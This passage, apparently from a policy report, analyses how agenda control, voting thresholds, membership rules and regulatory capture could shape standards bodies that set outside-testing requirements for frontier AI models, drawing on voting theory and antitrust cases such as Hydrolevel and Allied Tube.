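A committee's power also depends on whether the full membership can get around it. In *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast, 1987), Keith Krehbiel objects that congressional committees never had a final veto that their chamber could not circumvent. A standards body could give its members a way to take a text away from a working group, and the working group's veto would then be stronger the harder that procedure was to use.

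Gatekeeping can also bias a body's rules without distorting any single vote. Cox and McCubbins's *Setting the Agenda* makes this argument about the majority party in the US House of Representatives. A standards body might have ten rules, five laxer than the median member wants and five stricter. A group of developers controls the calendar and lets only the strict rules come up for revision. Each vote moves a rule to the median member's preferred position, as Black would predict, and so loosens it. The five lax rules stay as they are. Nobody had to pressure any member, and the voting record looks fair.

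The argument assumes that members vote on issues one at a time and that overruling the gatekeepers usually takes more effort than it is worth. Cox and McCubbins admit that House members can force a blocked bill to the floor, but they consider this possibility more theoretical than practical.

In their account of coalitions, the more the partners disagree, the less they want to let each other propose things and the more they value a veto. Developers that publish their models' weights and developers that keep theirs secret might never agree on a testing rule, but they could easily agree to keep one off the agenda. A divided industry is therefore more likely to block a standard than to write one, and I expect the same of a divided group of governments.

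### The order of the votes

Unlike days of testing, priorities often don't lie on a single scale. Suppose three members have to choose whether cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over the model gets the first share of a limited testing budget.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cyber | Biological | Loss of control |
| B | Biological | Loss of control | Cyber |
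| C | Loss of control | Cyber | Biological |

A and C prefer cyber to biological, A and B prefer biological to loss of control, and B and C prefer loss of control to cyber. Each member's ranking is sensible, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No option beats both of the others, so if the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the order the chair chooses decides the result.

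| First vote | Option held back | Winner if members vote for what they like | Winner if members think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber or biological | Loss of control | Loss of control | Biological |
| Biological or loss of control | Cyber | Cyber | Loss of control |
| Loss of control or cyber | Biological | Biological | Cyber |

If members vote for the option they prefer in each vote, the one that the chair saves for last always wins. Members who think ahead can avoid this. When the first vote is between cyber and biological, member A can see that cyber would lose the next vote to loss of control, A's last choice. So A votes for biological, which wins both votes. But a chair who expects members to think ahead can still make any of the dangers win by choosing a different order.

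McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that once a text covers two or more issues, a chain of majority votes can almost always lead from any starting point to any other. McKelvey (1979) proved this for a much wider range of preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*. A chair who controls the agenda could in principle lead a committee to an outcome that every member likes less than some available alternative.

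*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what such a chair would need. The chair must know everyone's preferences. Members must vote for whichever of two texts they like better, without thinking ahead, even when they can barely tell the two apart. The chair must be free to put up as many alternatives as necessary, however different. Finally, the status quo must enter the voting early. Under the usual Anglo-American procedure it enters last, so the final text has to beat it directly, and the chair has no more power than Romer and Rosenthal's proposer.

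Voters' foresight long seemed a good defense against the chair's control of the agenda, at least when the chair had to announce the whole sequence of votes in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) drops that requirement. In its model, the agenda setter makes one proposal per round, after seeing the result of the last vote, and whatever survives the final round becomes the policy. Everyone thinks ahead, and nobody can make binding promises.

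In one example, an agenda setter ranks four policies in the order w, x, y, z, and the committee starts at z. Different majorities prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. With three rounds left, the setter proposes y. The voters know that accepting y will eventually lead to w and that rejecting it will lead to x. A majority prefers w to x, so y passes, followed by x and then w. In the three-voter version, all three voters prefer z, the starting policy, to w.

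The agenda setter can get its favorite policy whenever every other policy has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that this condition almost always holds when a decision covers three or more issues, and usually fails with one or two. The setter can also create the condition by adding side payments to the deal. The result requires enough rounds of voting and a final deadline. If members can reopen the question forever, the setter has much less power. A chair who adds issues to a text and sets a December deadline may have good practical reasons for doing so, but both moves also increase the chair's power.

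### Who holds these powers in standards work

A standards committee seldom has a single agenda setter. Different people may write the first draft, define the scope, chair the meetings and decide when to revise the text.

Whoever writes the first draft has full proposal power only if the others cannot change it. Most drafts go out for comment, which brings the process closer to free amendment. But amending the rules for scoring cheating attempts requires data and people who understand the scoring, and a small member may have neither. As the deadline approaches, members may have to choose between the existing draft and no standard. The US center had some of this advantage because it wrote early drafts for the international network's guide.

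Defining the scope is a form of gatekeeping that happens before there is a text to amend. If the scope is "automated tests of capability", a member who wants to test whether models deceive their users can be told, without a vote, that the idea is interesting but belongs in another document. Scope also determines how many issues the members bargain over. A text that covers only the number of testing days keeps them near Black's single scale, while one that also covers access, publication and funding gives a skillful chair more ways to steer the outcome.

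The chair decides which comments to discuss together, in what order, and when to end the discussion. In many committees the chair also judges whether there is consensus. That judgment can matter more than the order of formal votes, because declaring consensus on a disputed point makes the disputed text the new status quo.

The power to schedule revisions is easy to overlook, but it may be the most valuable of the four in this field. Models change quickly, so a rule can get worse even if nobody changes it. Suppose the committee adopts a 30-day testing period, and two years later the institute thinks new models need 60 days. A member who wants short tests only has to keep the revision off the calendar. If the revision comes up, the institute will accept anything from 30 to 90 days, which gives the next drafter a wide range to choose from. A fixed review date, with the old rule in force until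 a new one passes, would weaken the gatekeeper but do little to limit the drafter.

### How far do drafters really get their way?

In the models, the drafter has several advantages that real drafters often lack, starting with knowledge of what the others want. Suppose that the status quo is zero and that the evaluator wants 60 days, but knows only that the institute wants either 20 or 30, with equal probability. A 60-day proposal fails half the time, leaving the evaluator 60 days short, so the average shortfall is 30 days. A 40-day proposal passes in either case and leaves it only 20 days short. Unless the evaluator likes gambling, it asks for 40. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), Romer and Rosenthal extended their model to uncertain turnout and a series of elections.

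The other members can also bargain, but a threat to reject the proposal works only if a majority makes it. With no rule in force, all five members prefer 10 days to none, so if the institute alone rejected the developer's proposal of 10 days, the proposal would still pass by four votes to one. The institute, the insurer and the evaluator could instead announce together that they will reject anything under 25 days. If the developer believes them, it will propose 25. In a single vote it has reason to doubt them, because rejecting 10 days would leave them with none. If the committee meets every few months, the three can give up one standard so that the developer believes them the next time.

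Repeated dealings can help the agenda setter too. Shepsle and Weingast describe how Senator James Buckley of New York tried to trim a large public works bill, but the only project he managed to remove, with the committee chairman's help, was one in his own state. They think such punishment works only where the people in charge regularly have something to give to or withhold from each opponent. Developers are in roughly that position toward evaluators who depend on access to their models.

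A voluntary standard adds another limit that none of these models includes. The evaluator gains little by winning a vote for 60 days if developers are free to ignore the result. A drafter who wants a strict rule must therefore satisfy the companies expected to follow it as well as the median member, a constraint that a drafter who wants a light rule doesn't face. Voluntary status thus favors the developer in the example even when the voting procedure is neutral.

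McKelvey's wandering committees are also less likely than they sound. Feld and colleagues use the term "yolk" for the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members' favorite points in half. If the yolk is a single point, that point beats every alternative, as in Black's theorem. If it is small, a chair who wants to lead the committee far from the center needs a very long series of votes or proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other, which members would probably notice. The order of votes is most dangerous when there are a few distinct options and no obvious compromise, as with the three dangers above.

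*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that, under certain conditions on how preferences are spread, the average member's favorite cannot lose if a challenger needs 64 percent of the votes.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people resist a drafter who asks for too much. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. A purely self-interested responder would take any positive amount, but proposers commonly offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent. In experiments where groups divide money by majority vote, proposers tend to get more than the others but less than the theory predicts. Students dividing a small sum are a poor substitute for delegates who answer to an employer, but the experiments make it doubtful that the three members who want 30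 days or more would simply accept 10.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the theory better, though it is messier. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on a base amount linked to its spending in 1916. If voters always got what the median voter wanted, the base should not affect current spending. If officials used the threat of a low fallback, districts with a small base should spend more. Later results from Oregon broadly fit the second prediction.

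Studies of legislatures give mixed results. Ali and colleagues cite findings that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural power, which suggests that donors value control of the agenda. When two American state legislatures changed their agenda rules without a large change in membership, the majority party lost fewer votes under the rules that let it block bills, though the difference was not enormous.

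Cox and McCubbins pointed to how rarely a bill passes the House against the wishes of most of the majority party. Patterson and Schwartz (2019), in *Agenda Setting in the U.S. House*, calculate that chance alone would produce about the same low rate. They add that such defeats are not evidence of lost control, because a party's leaders may sometimes intend them. This is a serious problem for anyone judging a standards body by its votes. The record contains only the proposals that reached a vote, so an investigator would also need the rejected scope requests, the comments that the chair set aside, and the revisions that were never scheduled.

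## Which rules of procedure give members more or less influence?

A drafter's power also depends on written rules about who gets a vote, how many votes it takes to pass a text, and how long outsiders have to object. A new body for frontier models would not have to invent these rules, because three documents, none of them about AI, already describe a fair standards process. Bodies that follow any of the three gain something of legal or commercial value.

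### Three existing rulebooks

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private nonprofit that accredits organizations to write American National Standards. Its *Essential Requirements* set the minimum procedure, and ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 edition remained in effect unchanged. Under that edition, the standards development process "should have a balance of interests" (ANSI, 2025). The historical criteria for balance are that "no single interest category constitutes more than one-third of the membership" of a voting body dealing with safety-related standards, and that "no single interest category constitutes a majority" of any other voting body. ANSI may approve a different formula. A body that meets neither the criteria nor an approved alternative has to reach out to the missing interests.

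The rule on dominance is firmer. The process "shall not be dominated by any single interest category, individual or organization", and dominance can come from "superior leverage, strength, or representation". But nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party claims in writing that it has occurred. An evaluator that needs the developers' permission to test their models might well decide not to make that claim.

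The second document is Circular A-119, in which the White House budget office tells federal agencies how to use private standards. OMB (2016) defines a voluntary consensus standards body as an association, organization or technical society that "plans, develops, establishes, or coordinates voluntary consensus standards" by a process with five attributes:

- **Openness:** interested parties get "meaningful opportunities to participate in standards development on a non-discriminatory basis".
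- **Balance:** there is "meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties", and "no single interest" dominates the decisions.
- **Due process:** the body publishes its procedures, gives notice and time to review drafts, shares objections, and has "a fair and impartial process for resolving conflicting views".
- **Appeals:** a process exists for "the impartial handling of procedural appeals".
- **Consensus:** this means "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity".

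Federal agencies must use standards from such bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and must report their reasons when they don't. A qualifying body's text can therefore end up in regulations and government contracts. OMB adds that methods of measurement or testing that are "primarily empirical" will ordinarily need less scrutiny than other standards. An evaluation standard could easily be mistaken for one of these methods, but METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, are a good reason to give it as much scrutiny as other standards.

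In November 2000, a World Trade Organization committee adopted six principles for international standards, reprinted in WTO (2017). They are transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension", which concerns poorer countries' ability to take part. The standard-setting process should not "give privilege to, or favour the interests of, a particular supplier", country or region. Membership should be open to relevant bodies from at least all WTO members. Openness also applies to proposing and accepting new work, so the principles address control of the agenda as well as voting.

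These principles matter because trade law gives international standards some force. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) explains that governments must use these standards as a basis for regulation but keep some freedom over which standard to choose and how to use it. A country could therefore come under pressure to follow a text it had no part in writing. NAAIMES, which has ten members, would have to show that other countries could join before its guides could count as international standards.

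All three documents leave a lot to interpretation. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it differently, sometimes dramatically so.

In a dispute over antivirus testing, the testing company NSS Labs sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) and some of its members under antitrust law. AMTSO and Symantec, one of its principal members, answered that a 2004 statute shields standards bodies from per se liability, under which a court condemns an agreement between competitors without weighing its effects. According to Contreras (2019), the Justice Department intervened in June 2019 to argue that the court should not yet dismiss the per se claims. The statute covers only bodies with openness, balance, due process, appeals and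 consensus, and whether AMTSO met those requirements was a question of fact. Developers who agree among themselves on how outsiders may test their models could face the same question.

### Who gets a seat

ANSI forbids "undue financial barriers" and does not let a standards body restrict voting to members of any organization, so a body in which only dues-paying companies vote would break its rules. Any flat fee favors large companies. A fee that rises with revenue is easier on small members but makes the body depend on the few members that pay most of the fees.

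ANSI also forbids unreasonable technical qualifications for a seat. This rule matters more for frontier models than for most products because few people outside the developers have tested unreleased models. If a seat required several years of that experience, most candidates would be current or former employees of the companies whose models are being tested.

Existing members often help decide who joins. At ACCT (2025), which writes standards for ropes courses and zip lines, voting members select new voting members. They must consider balance, the danger of dominance, and each applicant's interest and qualifications. These criteria are sensible, but whoever holds the first seats applies them. The roofing association SPRI (2023) allows each organization only one place on its voting list, which helps small members and makes it harder to pack a vote with colleagues.

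Limits on interest categories work only if members are classified correctly. ANSI asks its standards bodies to consider at least producers, users and a general-interest group, and suggests others, such as insurers, labor, regulators and testing laboratories. It classifies members by the interests of their employers or sponsors, so a consultant whom a developer pays to attend would normally be grouped with the developers.

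The current rules also forbid creating categories to avoid the balance requirements. The section on balance in ANSI (2008) had no such ban. It also listed trade associations among the possible extra categories, but the 2025 list does not. Under the older list, companies could have filled the producers' seats and sent their trade association to take another seat.

Cloud companies are hard to classify. Suppose a 12-member body has four developers, four users and four general-interest members. Microsoft could reasonably sit as a user, since it builds products on other companies' models, but it also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Amazon is in a similar position with Anthropic. If both sat as users, six of the 12 members would have a financial stake in developers' test results, even though the developers' category was within the one-third limit.

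Independent members have interests too. ISHN, a workplace-safety trade publication, described a committee writing an ANSI standard on safety management. Large and small companies on the committee disagreed about whether employers should have to pay for training, which most large corporations already did. The committee also expected a fight over mandatory outside audits, and some business representatives had opposed the whole standard as a "consultant's full-employment act". Evaluators on a frontier model committee would likewise be voting on the demand for their own services, which is a reason to put them in a separate category from members who have nothing to sell.

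### What a vote is worth

In ANSI's example of a consensus rule, more than half of the members must return a ballot, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those who vote yes or no must approve. Under this rule, a category with a third of the seats can block a text if all its members vote no and one other member abstains or doesn't vote. If the four developers on the 12-member body vote no and everyone else votes yes, the text passes, because eight of 12 is exactly two-thirds. If one of the eight abstains or doesn't vote, the text fails, because seven of 11 is only 64 percent.

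If the subject is not safety-related, the developers may hold six of the 12 seats and can block anything when they all vote. A test for help with biological weapons is surely safety-related, but developers could argue that a general capability test isn't. Abstentions can also allow a text to pass with the votes of only two of the 12 members, for example if seven members cast ballots and four abstain, two vote yes and one votes no.

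Bodies can also give some members more votes than others, but a member's share of the votes is then a poor guide to its influence. The American lawyer John Banzhaf made this point in 1965 about the county government in Nassau, New York. Six representatives there had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 of the 115 to pass. Any two of the top three could pass it, so the other three members, including the one with 21 votes, could never change a result.

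The Banzhaf index measures how often a member could change the result. It covers every possible group of members with enough votes to pass a text. A member has a swing in a group if the group would not have enough votes without that member. A member's index is its number of swings divided by the total number of swings for all members.

The number of votes needed to pass a text affects members' influence, which can be measured by counting swings. A member has a swing in each group that can pass a text with that member's votes but not without them. Suppose a board has three developers with three votes each and four independent members with one vote each, 13 votes in all. If a text needs seven votes, each independent has a swing in six groups. Three of these consist of two developers and the independent, and three consist of one developer and all four independents. The independents have 24 swings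 together and the developers have 30 each, so the independents have 21 percent of the 114 swings, less than their 31 percent of the votes. If a text needs nine votes, the independents have 36 of 99 swings, or 36 percent.

If the three developers agree in advance, their nine votes can pass anything under either rule, and the independents have no power. The index doesn't reflect this because it treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. A reformer who looked only at the index would recommend the nine-vote rule.

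| Rule for passing a text | Independents' share of swings | Independents needed by a united developer bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 13 votes | 24 of 114 (21%) | 0 |
| 9 of 13 votes | 36 of 99 (36%) | 0 |
| 10 of 13 votes | 16 of 64 (25%) | 1 |
| Majority in each category | 48 of 78 (62%) | 3 |

Raising the requirement from nine votes to ten stops the developers' bloc from acting alone, yet the independents' index falls from 36 to 25 percent, so the index is misleading at the very point where the independents gain protection. That protection is still weak, because the developers have to win over only one of four independents, perhaps one that hopes for their business. Requiring a majority in each category, meaning two developers and three independents, gives much stronger protection, but it also lets two developers block any text, however many others want it.

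### Consensus as a veto

The closer a consensus rule comes to unanimity, the more it gives each member a veto. In the earlier committee, the members want 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60 days of outside testing, and no rule is in force. Each member accepts any proposal up to twice its preferred number of days, because it would rather have no rule than a longer requirement.

| Votes needed | Result if the developer drafts | Result if the evaluator drafts |
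|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10 days | 60 days |
| 4 of 5 | 10 days | 40 days |
| 5 of 5 | 10 days | 20 days |

The developer gets its 10 days in every case, while the evaluator loses 20 days for each additional vote required. When there is no existing rule, requiring consensus limits a drafter who wants a strict rule but not one who wants a light rule.

Once a strict rule exists, the advantage shifts to the other side. If the rule is already 40 days, majority voting would let the developer cut it to 20, while a four-vote requirement would let the insurer and the evaluator keep it at 40. Supporters of strict testing might therefore want a lower voting threshold for adopting a standard than for weakening it, though developers would probably recognize the motive and object.

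Negotiating past a veto also takes time. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet, makes decisions by what it calls rough consensus. The chair of each working group judges whether participants have reached it, without a formal vote, and a persistent minority can delay a text for a long time. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, linked a slowdown in the IETF's production of standards between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain from them as the internet became commercial.

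The research compared proposed standards with other documents from the same committees. These documents went through the same routine delays but did not set a standard, so companies had less to fight over. An early estimate from this work found that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation grew by 30 points in the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months for a typical standard. The comparison accounts for ordinary backlogs, but companies may also have been drawn to the hardest technical problems, so some of the eight months may not be due to conflict.

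Eight months is a long time for a test of frontier models. METR was still testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September ARC Prize was scoring that model's successor.

### Who writes, and whose name is on the draft

Accepting amendments reduces the power of whoever makes a proposal, but committee members who write a lot still do better. Weiss and Sirbu (1990), in *Technological Choice in Voluntary Standards Committees*, compared the companies behind winning and losing proposals in committees that had to choose between competing technologies. Winning coalitions tended to contain larger firms and to submit more written contributions. The market share of companies that would buy the technology also mattered, but the sellers' market share did not.

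Companies may write more about proposals they expect to win, so the study can't establish that paperwork decides the outcome. The result on buyers is more encouraging for a field with a few powerful sellers. If governments, banks and hospitals that buy access to models took part in setting a testing standard, they might have more influence on it than their technical knowledge would suggest.

*Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011) has better evidence about cause and effect. Anyone could submit a draft to the IETF, which announced new drafts by e-mail. When submissions were unusually heavy, the announcements replaced some authors' names with "et al." The researchers could therefore compare what happened to drafts by well-known and obscure authors when readers saw the names and when they didn't.

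Names explained up to three-quarters of the gap in publication between famous and lesser-known authors. The effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed a screening and got closer scrutiny. That suggests famous authors benefited mostly because readers had too many drafts and had to choose which to open. A frontier evaluation committee could give every proposal a proper first reading, or hide the authors' names until then. Hiding names would work less well with only four or five developers, because a draft that discusses one company's memory features more or less identifies its author.

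Much of the writing of standards happens before the formal committee meets. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, studied 3GPP, which develops specifications for mobile networks. Using several years of data on the same companies, she found that those that worked with their peers in outside industry consortia contributed more to new 3GPP specifications. The analysis controlled for many differences between companies, but ambition might still explain some of the link, since an ambitious company might both join consortia and write specifications.

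AI developers already meet in the Frontier Model Forum, and the six companies behind the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly on common standards. Evaluators and customers could receive a draft that the developers have discussed for months. Balanced seating gives them a vote on it, but they may not know which alternatives the developers rejected.

### Comments, appeals and secrecy

A comment period lets outsiders object before a text becomes final. ANSI's 2008 rules required 30 days if its bulletin could print the full text of a revision, 45 if the public could quickly get an electronic copy, and 60 otherwise. The 2025 edition requires at least 60 days in total if an interested party in a WTO country requests it, with exceptions for safety, health and the environment. Frontier model tests might well fall under the safety exception. A METR time-horizon evaluation takes at least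 a week or two, so 30 days gives an outsider time for perhaps one serious check of a proposed method.

ANSI also lets the comment period overlap with the final vote, which favors members over outsiders. As a safeguard, members must then see every unresolved objection and any substantive change, and may change their votes. Each objector must get a written answer with reasons. The committee doesn't have to agree, but having to answer makes it somewhat embarrassing to ignore a good objection.

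Existing standards have a small advantage over new ones. If, within 30 days of a project's announcement, someone objects that it duplicates or conflicts with an American National Standard, the parties must normally discuss the objection before the new draft can go to public review. The outcome isn't binding, but the owner of the first standard on testing AI agents could delay a rival text by up to about three months.

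Appeals under ANSI's rules deal mainly with procedure. A member can complain that the committee never considered the member's data on cheating attempts, but usually not that the committee drew the wrong conclusion from the data. The appellant must show harm, and may ask the body to waive or reduce any fee. Parties may also appeal a failure to act at any time, so they have some recourse if a chair never schedules a revision.

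Appeals can favor whoever gains from delay. ISHN reported that trade groups appealed an ANSI standard on strains and sprains in construction, partly because they feared the federal safety regulator would use it to cite employers. ANSI had adopted the standard on June 4, and a decision on the appeal was due the following February. A defender of the standard complained that it already contained 90 percent of what the objectors wanted. Developers may also fight a voluntary AI standard hard if they expect a regulator to use it.

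The effects of secrecy are harder to judge. ANSI requires standards bodies to disclose members' names, affiliations and interest categories on request, which takes little effort and helps outsiders notice an unbalanced committee. Publishing each member's vote would reveal coalitions, but it would also let a developer see which evaluator voted against it. A secret ballot protects the evaluator but makes it easier for any member to break a public promise.

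Confidential evidence is also a problem because members without access to it cannot check it. For example, a developer can tell the committee that a proposed test gives absurd results on its unreleased model. An evaluator that has tested the model may know the claim is false but be unable to say so if it signed an agreement like the one that gave OpenAI approval over METR's June report.

### The cost of turning up

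Even when membership is free, members need staff to read drafts, run experiments and attend meetings. Spring and Weiss (1994) proposed a framework for identifying who carries this burden and who benefits, who are often different people. A specialist working half-time on a standard takes up 5 percent of staff time at a ten-person evaluator, but only 0.01 percent at a developer with 5,000 employees, which can also send a lawyer.

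Frequent meetings and long drafts favor large companies, even when everyone has an equal vote. OMB tells agencies to consider whether fees and forms of participation keep out small businesses, public interest groups and the general public. The WTO principles likewise warn against excluding developing countries "de facto". Remote meetings and travel grants help outsiders attend, but outsiders must still pay for the computing time they need to test a proposed method.

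### With only a few developers

Phones and networks from different companies have to connect, so companies in the IETF and 3GPP lose money without a standard even when they disagree about what it should be. AI developers can sell models without a shared evaluation standard, so those that dislike a proposed test can wait without losing sales. This difference probably matters more than the size of the IETF and 3GPP, and it may make the extra delay in frontier evaluation longer than the IETF's eight months.

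Four developers can agree more easily than dozens of companies can, which also makes them more likely to vote as a bloc. Bloc voting is the situation that the Banzhaf index handles worst and a required majority in each category handles best. Category majorities are therefore worth considering for any body that developers help to run, including the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan.

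A developer can also leave a voluntary body. If one of four leading companies does, the standard no longer covers a large part of the field, and the other three have to wonder whether careful testing is losing them customers. Even if the written rules require only nine of 13 votes, members who fear a walkout will look for a text that every large developer can accept. In practice, each large developer then has a veto, unless a law or a major customer requires the standard anyway.

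## What is capture, and how has it happened in other standards bodies?

Capture means that the companies a body regulates have steered it toward their own interest and away from its public purpose. A large developer that gets a shorter test by threatening to walk out has influenced the standard, but it has not necessarily captured the body that wrote it. A company can also win an argument in committee without capturing the body, and a rule that suits a company may also be a good rule.

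### What counts as capture

In the classic work on capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. A rule that keeps out new competitors may be worth millions to each existing company and cost each customer a few dollars. The companies therefore have good reason to pay for lobbying, while hardly any customer will take the time to learn that the rule exists. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

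This explains why capture is likely but doesn't help much in recognizing it. A rule can benefit an industry without being captured, as when a hygiene rule makes food safer and wins back nervous customers. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture has to state the public interest that the rule should serve, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. They also want the shift to be consistent or repeated, so one bad ruling isn't enough.

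This is hard to prove, because companies seldom write down such intentions. It is even harder for frontier models, because people disagree about which dangers matter most. Anyone alleging capture must be able to say which test would have served the public before they can show that developers moved the standard away from it.

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the rule still does some good, and strong if the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Suppose 30 days of outside testing would serve the public best, but developers steer the committee to require only 10. If 10 days of testing still catches some dangers, the capture is weak. It is strong if hospitals and banks see the resulting certificate, stop doing their own checks and end up less safe than before.

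Capture can also happen through a shared outlook. In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators adopt the industry's views because they identify with its people, admire them or spend a lot of time with them. This can happen without bribery and possibly without anyone intending it, so it doesn't fit well with the requirement of intent. It is also hard to distinguish from learning. An evaluator who returns from a year inside a developer convinced that a test is useless may have absorbed the company's attitude or may have correctly learned that the test doesn't work.

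The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) considers it ethical and valuable for people with a stake in a standard to help write it, provided that the interests are balanced and everyone discloses theirs and acts in good faith. It becomes a problem when they use their position to slant the text or its interpretation. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, from the two US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the FTC, likewise finds little wrong with a company giving a standards body accurate technical information on safety problems in a competitor's product. Other members can check such information and respond to it, but they can't do this with a block of hired votes.

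### Why a company might want a strict rule

In the earlier examples the developer always wanted less testing, but a company may also favor an expensive rule if it hurts its competitors more than itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983).

Suppose that a compulsory test costs $5 million per model. A developer with $10 billion in revenue hardly notices, but five start-ups with $20 million each leave the market. If the large developer picks up $30 million of their sales and keeps $12 million of that as profit, it gains $7 million after paying for the test. The developer could sincerely praise the rule as a safety measure and still profit from it.

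A developer's support for strict testing is therefore weak evidence about whose interest the rule serves. The start-ups' models might need a $5 million test. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, one would have to ask whether a cheaper test would have protected the public about as well, and whether the large developer had worked to stop it from being considered.

### One letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler code that most US states have made law. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a short time delay, so that surging and bubbling water would not trip it needlessly. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over an important M&M customer, Brooklyn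 Union Gas.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes M&M's response. John James, an M&M vice president, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurer. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M executive signed the letter.

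ASME's staff forwarded the inquiry, as usual, to Hardin, who could answer without consulting the subcommittee as long as he called his answer unofficial. He wrote that a time delay left no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An appeals court later pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a device placed high enough would still stop the fuel in time. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on the society's letterhead on April 29, 1971. M&M's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

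Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 the full committee replied that the code did not forbid time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. In 1974, after an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975.

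Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. M&M settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The jury set damages at $3.3 million, and the judgment of February 1979 was for $7.5 million, according to Judge Lumbard's appeals opinion. The appeals court upheld ASME's liability but found the sum excessive and sent it back for recalculation. The Supreme Court also upheld ASME's liability, by six votes to three, in May 1982, 11 years after the letter.

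The Hydrolevel case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The code had an obvious public purpose, the ruling departed from it in M&M's favor, and people at M&M had planned this. Some evidence also suggests that M&M did this more than once. In November 1973 an M&M executive praised James's skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" for M&M products. The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with a market share of over 70 percent. He was trying to save James's job and may have exaggerated, but few capture cases include evidence this explicit.

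### 155 new members

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises its National Electrical Code every three years, and many states and cities copy it into law. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, asked the association to approve its plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. The code already allowed steel conduit. A panel of specialists first rejected the plastic version, then approved it in December 1979. The proposal still needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

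At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel side's lawyer explained how it had won that vote. The NFPA had 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote. Allied, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 members for the meeting, including executives, sales agents and a sales director's wife. Recruits from the other steel companies brought the total to 230 votes. On May 20, 1980, plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

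The steel companies spent over $100,000 on memberships and attendance, according to Casebriefs' *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a commercial summary for law students. That is roughly $435 a vote. Justice William Brennan wrote for the Court that group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and that none spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition.

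The NFPA's board denied Carlon's appeal because, according to Casebriefs, the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. Carlon sued in October 1981. The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's consensus process and awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

The trial judge then threw out the verdict, reasoning that the NFPA resembled a legislature. Under the Noerr doctrine, companies may jointly ask the government for a law that hurts their competitors, even by deceptive means, without breaking antitrust law. The appeals court restored the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* in June 1988, eight years after the vote. The Court ruled that following the association's rules was not a sufficient defense, because a private body with commercially interested members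 needs safeguards against bias, and rules without those safeguards cannot make its members' conduct lawful.

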